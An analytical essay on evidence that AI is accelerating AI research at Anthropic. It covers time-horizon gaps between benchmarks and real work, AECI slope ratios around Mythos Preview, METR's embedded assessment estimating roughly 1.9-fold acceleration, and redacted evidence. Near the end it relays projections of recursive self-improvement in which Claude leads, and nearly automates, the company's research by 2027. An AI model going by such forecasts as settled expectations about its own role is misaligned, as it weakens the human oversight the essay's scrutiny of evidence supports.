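In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such records contradict the benchmark trend. He calculates from the companies' data that the time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the ECI are 41 times as long for Google (roughly 6 hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly 9 hours). Naam also compares the records with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, which he finds too high by a factor of more than 100. He attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. A METR experiment from March supports his explanation, finding that maintainers of open-source projects would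 have rejected about half of the recent agents' code changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

Part of the gap comes from how people estimate human time. METR's benchmark times are for generally skilled programmers, but a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are for its own specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3-fold. At a doubling time of four months, AI would close a fixed gap of that size in about seven months.

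A constant gap doesn't affect the rate of progress, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. This result may depend on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough estimate of the horizon at other thresholds, using METR's logistic curve and the logarithmic midpoint of each range. The 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than on benchmarks. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve is based on only two data points, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data, but the same records can support very different growth rates.

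Real tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's benchmark. If 15% of its assignments had been impossible because of a vague request or a broken tool, it would have had to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On METR's curve, its horizon at 94% was only about two and a half minutes. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore shorten an 80% horizon tenfold. Naam adjusts for such tasks, but an error of a few percentage points in that adjustment would greatly change his answer.

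In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, which predates Naam's post, Paleka objects to predicting acceleration from what agents can do alone, because companies can speed up research by combining people with AI. Agents can turn instructions into code, find bugs, monitor experiments and flag data that look wrong. These jobs take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can collect plenty of examples to train models on. Choosing good ideas is much harder to train for, because evidence of whether an idea was good is scarce and arrives late. If companies concentrate on the trainable jobs, research gets faster even though no agent can do a project by itself.

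OpenAI's records partly support this: agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but were used very little for planning. Still, the title of Paleka's post is too strong. As long as people have to choose the ideas and correct the agents, their time limits the gain, and the more agents can do alone, the less of that time is needed. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that research is far from automatic, but weak evidence about whether it has sped up.

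### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI speeds up research in general, discoveries should become more frequent in fields where someone keeps count. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for this in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. METR's AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

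Security flaws show the sharpest acceleration. The table converts the counts for the first six to eight months of 2026 to a yearly pace.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Pace in 2026 relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 2.5× | 1.3% |

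The number of discoveries can grow faster than the number of important ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly than the number disclosed, although exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. Credits are also an unreliable measure of AI's share of discoveries, since finders may not mention the tools they used.

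In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Papers are easier to produce than discoveries, so METR also checked established lists of open problems. AI helped solve three of those problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra that was disproved by a counterexample. METR considers an acceleration likely but calls the evidence from the lists weak, because such solutions are rare in any year.

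The records on algorithms are closest to AI research, and they show no clear acceleration. METR followed seven long-running series, including contests to train small models quickly, a chess program, data compression and the theory of matrix multiplication. AI contributed records to two of them. AI from the company Hiverge cut the fastest time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, an improvement that was not unusually large for that contest. In the speedrun for training a GPT-2-sized model, five AI contributions made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no change in that trend in 2026.

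METR finds this puzzling, since AI systems have set several records on other optimisation problems. One explanation is that far more money has gone into finding security flaws with AI than into these contests. Another is that a large gain in one part of a system may hardly improve the whole. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

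AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret for commercial reasons, which would make the public contests a poor guide to their internal pace. Outsiders may also be working on algorithms with weaker tools than Anthropic's own researchers have, because Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models.

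## Whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic began comparing the recent and earlier slopes of its trend on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, to check whether AI was speeding up its research. At first the company accepted that the trend had steepened but denied that AI was the reason. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Seven months after its first assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

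### The bend at Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break the trend. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, with wide error bars. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method as a two-piece linear fit, with one straight line for the older models and another for the newer ones.

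Two numbers from Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, are enough to roughly reconstruct this range. Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 AECI points a year, based on eight models up to Opus 4.6, and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. Suppose Anthropic's models followed the old line exactly until a breakpoint six months before Mythos Preview's release, then climbed in a straight line to Mythos Preview. The old trend would have added 6.8 points in those six months, but the models would have gained 6.8 + 5.8 = 12.6 points, so the ratio of the new slope to the old is 12.6 divided by 6.8, or about 1.85.

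| Breakpoint before Mythos Preview | Gain on the old trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.85 |
| 4.5 months (about when Opus 4.5 came out) | 5.1 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 months (about when Opus 4.6 came out) | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 months | 1.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

Breakpoints between six months and one and a half months before the release thus give almost exactly the range that Anthropic published. The match is partly luck, since Anthropic fitted its lines to all the models and not just the last one. But the table shows that the range is so wide because each row spreads the same 5.8 extra points over a different length of time.

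All the ratios also depend on one model's score. If Mythos Preview's true score was 2 points lower, the ratio falls to 1.6 for the six-month breakpoint and 2.7 for the two-month breakpoint. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. A safer claim is that Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the old trend (5.8 points divided by 13.6 points a year). This estimate doesn't require a breakpoint, but it doesn't show whether the next model will be further ahead.

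### Anthropic's case against AI as the cause

Anthropic acknowledged that the gains were above its previous trend, but determined that they were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". It concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one, the threshold as its policy then worded it. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

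This attribution is the most direct part of Anthropic's case, since the company knows which changes made the model better. But even if people have all the important ideas, much of the speed of their research can still come from AI. Suppose a researcher has an idea for a training method that would take her twelve weeks to build and test alone, but eight with coding agents. A record of who had which idea would not show AI's contribution, although the result came four weeks sooner. If research consisted only of such projects, one after another, it would go 1.5 times as fast. To rule out this kind of speedup, Anthropic would have to compare how long projects took.

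The dates support Anthropic's position. An early version of Mythos Preview became available for internal use on February 24, so the research behind it relied on Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR later agreed in part, concluding that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

Anthropic also cited its staff survey as evidence that AI had not caused the bend, estimating that the reported 4-fold uplift was too small to double the pace of progress. However, the survey measured help from the finished model, which can't have sped up work done before it existed. The survey therefore doesn't help explain the bend, but it was a warning that the model could speed up work on its successors.

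Others doubted the fourfold figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one literal reading of it, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. Its author thought this very unlikely. A smaller true uplift would make Anthropic's conclusion more secure, but it would also be a reason to trust the company's survey less.

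Another consideration was that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. This is good evidence against full automation but poor evidence against a doubling. METR (2026) raised the same objection to the company's February risk report. Kwa (2026) estimates an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, which supports the objection, although he notes that colleagues at METR disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

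Finally, Anthropic warned that the index was uncertain, particularly in its choice of benchmarks. If the bend is only a measurement error, there is no speedup to explain. But even Anthropic's lowest published ratio was close to 2, so the company could not rely on measurement error alone and also needed the attribution argument.

### A larger model

Mythos Preview was also the first of a new, larger class of Claude models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that the model's training compute may have been above Anthropic's own trend, even if it wasn't unusual for the industry. It also suggests that Anthropic's internal benchmarks may have inflated the score. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours, the analysis projects 87 hours for Mythos Preview, almost three doublings in two months. METR's tasks showed only that the horizon was at least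 16 hours, so they could not confirm this figure.

Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 ECI points with a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. If an AECI point is worth about the same, the 5.8-point jump corresponds to roughly a 2.4-fold increase. A training run 2.4 times the size implied by the old trend could therefore explain the whole jump, without better methods or help from AI. Moving to a larger class of model could easily require that much more compute.

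A larger training run produces a one-time jump in benchmark scores, after which progress continues at the old rate unless runs keep growing faster than before. If AI is speeding up research, however, progress should stay faster, and smaller models should benefit too.

Anthropic placed Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. This early result fits the idea that size caused most of the jump, because a method that worked equally well in all models should have raised Opus's score too. But methods could still have caused most of the jump if they help mainly large models. And if Anthropic used Mythos Preview to train Opus 4.7, Opus may have stayed near the old trend only because of an unusual amount of help from AI.

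Opus 4.7 did not change the official slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and Anthropic fits the trend only to models that advance its frontier. This rule is reasonable for tracking the best model, but it excludes observations that could show a jump was a one-off. Counting both models equally would put Anthropic about 3.4 points above its old trend instead of 5.8. The ratio would then be about 1.5 for the six-month breakpoint and 2.5 for the two-month breakpoint.

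In the spring of 2026, Todd thought these releases could be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell. The public scores didn't support a much stronger conclusion, because one model was far above the line and the next was almost on it.

### From "factors other than AI" to "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. By its August 2026 risk report, it no longer denied that AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company now believed AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. The company had also become less confident about this because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating.

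Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

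METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two", which was true but gave readers no way to tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. Anthropic's error bars are so wide that it makes no practical difference whether the central estimate is just above or just below 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

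Zvi reports speedup estimates from two later system cards. The estimate was at least 1.5-fold in the card for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and about 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5.

| Document | Figure | Position on a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card (April) | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | Trend steeper, but not because of AI |
| Opus 4.7 card | 1.0 point above the old trend | No new slope ratio |
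| Risk report, public version (August) | None | AI speeds up research, but by less than 2 |
| Risk report, private version (August) | Just below 2 | Plausibly above 2 |
| Opus 5.5 card (September) | At least 1.5 | Below 2 not excluded, nor above |
| Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 | Central figure below 2 |
| METR's assessment (November) | Slope ratio of 1.9 | Around twice the old rate |

The ratios were as high as 4.3 in April, just under 2 in August and 1.5 in September. They mostly don't conflict, because they measure different things. In April, Anthropic compared a few months of progress with its older trend, and a short period can give a very high ratio. In August, it compared its research with what the same staff would have achieved without AI. That number would be lower than the slope ratio if something besides AI had also raised the pace, and higher if unaided research had slowed down.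 The September figure is a lower bound ("at least 1.5"), so it is compatible with both 1.7 and 1.9.

The remaining shift is in the cause Anthropic gave for the acceleration. In April, it attributed the acceleration to something other than AI, and in August, it said AI was speeding up research by a factor that might exceed 2. Both statements can be correct, because the first was about research Anthropic had done by the winter and the second was about research it was doing in the summer, with much better tools.

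### METR's access

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff working inside Anthropic to find out whether capabilities inside the company were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

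Anthropic gave METR data that no outsider had seen together before, and Zvi quotes METR's summary of it. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also included headcounts, records attributing advances to particular employees, surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping, and figures on how much code the company produced and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

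These records fill several of the gaps in the public evidence. An outsider who sees a model's score rise doesn't know how much compute went into it or how many more people worked on it, but METR could look up both. It could also see models months before their release, or models that Anthropic might never release.

The team depended on Anthropic in other ways. The company withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

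METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

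### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings almost 23 months of progress at the old pace. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

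METR considered everything it saw, not just this calculation, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the calculation's confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave METR estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

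When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the ratios may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A small error is enough for the first reading to hold. Suppose the old rate was 13.6 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and the new rate is 1.9 times as high, or 25.8 points in the following year. If Anthropic's best model of October 2025 was 3.5 points better than its score, the gain before that date rises from 21.5 to 25 points, and the gain after it falls from 25.8 to 22.3. The ratio of the new rate to the old then drops to 1.4. An error at the breakpoint affects both rates, making the old slope too shallow and the new one too steep. An equal error at the start of the series would instead make the old slope too steep and the ratio too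 low, so this reading requires scores that were too low specifically near the breakpoint.

On the second reading, other companies' scores overstated their models' ability, and Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. Testing the autumn 2025 models on new tasks that no company had trained for could help decide between the two readings. If Anthropic's models from that period exceeded what their AECI scores predict by more than its older and newer models did, that would support the first reading.

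The index is biased toward easily checked tasks. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. For example, if the normal rate were a fifth higher than the rate measured for those years, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

### The unreleased models

METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists them by the codenames METR received. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. There was also an unreleased model from 2022.

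A small rise in the overall ratio can require a large rise at the end of the series. Suppose the estimate of 1.7 covered the nine months since October 2025 and the estimate of 1.9 covered twelve. With an old trend of 13.6 points a year, the models would have gained 17.3 points after nine months and 25.8 after twelve. The last three months would then have added 8.5 points, which is 2.5 times the old pace. That figure would rest on only two or three models, so it would be much less certain than the average for the year.

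Zvi thinks the unreleased models settle an important dispute. With only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace of improvement had not otherwise changed. He writes that this is no longer possible once the internal models are on the graph. His argument is good, since a one-time move to a larger class of model would not keep lifting later models further above the old trend line. But with so few models, it is hard to tell a single jump from a faster pace, and a series of jumps, each due to a larger training run, would look much like a faster pace.

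Graphs like this usually plot public models by release date, but an unreleased model can only be plotted by an internal date, such as the end of its training. Mixing the two kinds of date can by itself make progress appear to accelerate. For example, if a model completes a 25.8-point gain in twelve months but would have been released two months later, dating it by release spreads the gain over fourteen months and lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. A fair comparison has to date old and new models by the same event, which is possible with Anthropic's records but not with public data.

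The index can also understate how much a new model helps research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August figures put Model 2 only 1.5 AECI points ahead, which is less than six weeks of progress on the old trend. But it was well ahead on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. Such a model counts for little in a benchmark trend, even though it might considerably speed up the development of its successors.

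### From a faster pace to its cause

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, guessing about 80%. It reached this estimate largely by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it had the compute figures to check this.

A slope ratio of 1.9 means about 12 points a year more than on the old trend. By the same conversion as for Mythos Preview, producing those extra points with larger models would have required training compute to end the year at more than six times the level its old growth rate implied. A 2.4-fold excess might go unnoticed in one unusual training run, but someone with access to all the runs would hardly overlook a sixfold one. Larger models are therefore a plausible explanation for the jump in April but an implausible one for the year as a whole.

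An argument by elimination has to rule out every plausible alternative, and training compute is only one of many. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments, spent more on training data or had more good ideas than usual that year. METR had data on several of these, but Anthropic redacted much of that evidence, so readers can't see how METR weighed them.

METR's second line of evidence was interviews and surveys of staff, which it found consistent with AI having doubled the pace. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole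 company by as much. With the range of exponents that other estimates imply, a 12-fold productivity gain would multiply progress by 1.6 to 2.6, so the polls are consistent with a doubling but also with quite different conclusions.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. This is consistent with AI accelerating development without automated researchers. It also makes AI's share of the progress hard to measure, since people and models both contribute to nearly every advance.

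The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's share, the pace would still be 1.18 times the old one. AI would thus have multiplied Anthropic's progress by 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6, compared with having only the AI help of the earlier period. For this factor to reach 2 with the same 80% share, the pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one. The true effect of AI is somewhat larger than 1.6 if the tools of 2024 and 2025 already helped, or if unaided research was getting harder.

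METR thought that AI's share of the speedup had grown over time and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If so, the breakpoint in the data does not mark when AI became the main cause, and the two may be many months apart. The AECI trend alone could not have shown when AI became the main cause, because the line would look the same whatever the cause.

METR also looked for limits that might end the acceleration and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data for the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The public version leaves out most of the analysis behind this conclusion.

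### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic had started the project with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He promised that within weeks there would be a report on the company's pace and its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

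Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite, writing that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In a companion review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of research, and a model can help double that pace without being able to cause a catastrophe.

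One could argue either way from the public numbers alone. Anthropic's policy requires the pace to double compared with both its past record and the rate the company would expect without much AI help. The central slope ratio is 1.9, and the multiplier that follows from METR's guess about AI's share is 1.6, so a strict reader could say that neither condition was met. But METR's interval extends well above 2, the policy also counts a doubling that the company merely expects, and the pace seemed to be rising. A company that waited until the lower end of the interval passed 2 would probably recognise the acceleration many months late.

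Anthropic settled which reading it would act on when it relied on the expected pace in its November 10 announcement to investors. The announcement doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, because both draw on the same internal data and two Anthropic researchers took part in METR's analysis.

Some readers saw the result as a reason to expect much more. Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted a projection from Todd, based on Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. In that projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. METR's finding about bottlenecks makes them less far-fetched, but METR has little confidence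 in it.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This counts in favour of the result, because the investigators were not trying to confirm what they already believed. However, the team had some disagreement, and Brinsa notes that the central estimate was the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

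Brinsa's main objection is that the public received the verdict without the evidence. Readers can partly assess the AECI estimate, and on that evidence the acceleration could be as low as 1.1 under some choices. To be more confident, they have to trust METR's reading of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Zvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

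McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR is worried about. This is a serious reason to hide the methods, but a weaker reason to hide aggregate numbers, such as headcount growth or the share of advances that staff credit to AI. Those numbers would help readers check the attribution without explaining how to train a better model. Still, even aggregate figures can reveal something useful to competitors, such as which stage of training produced most of a company's gains.

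Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But the same finding brings it closer to obligations under its own policy and strengthens the case for regulation. As a safeguard against either bias, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which depended on redacted material.

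Someone else could check the evidence without publishing it. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A second group of experts with the same access could also repeat the analysis independently, including the choice of breakpoint, the dating of unreleased models and the division between AI and other causes.
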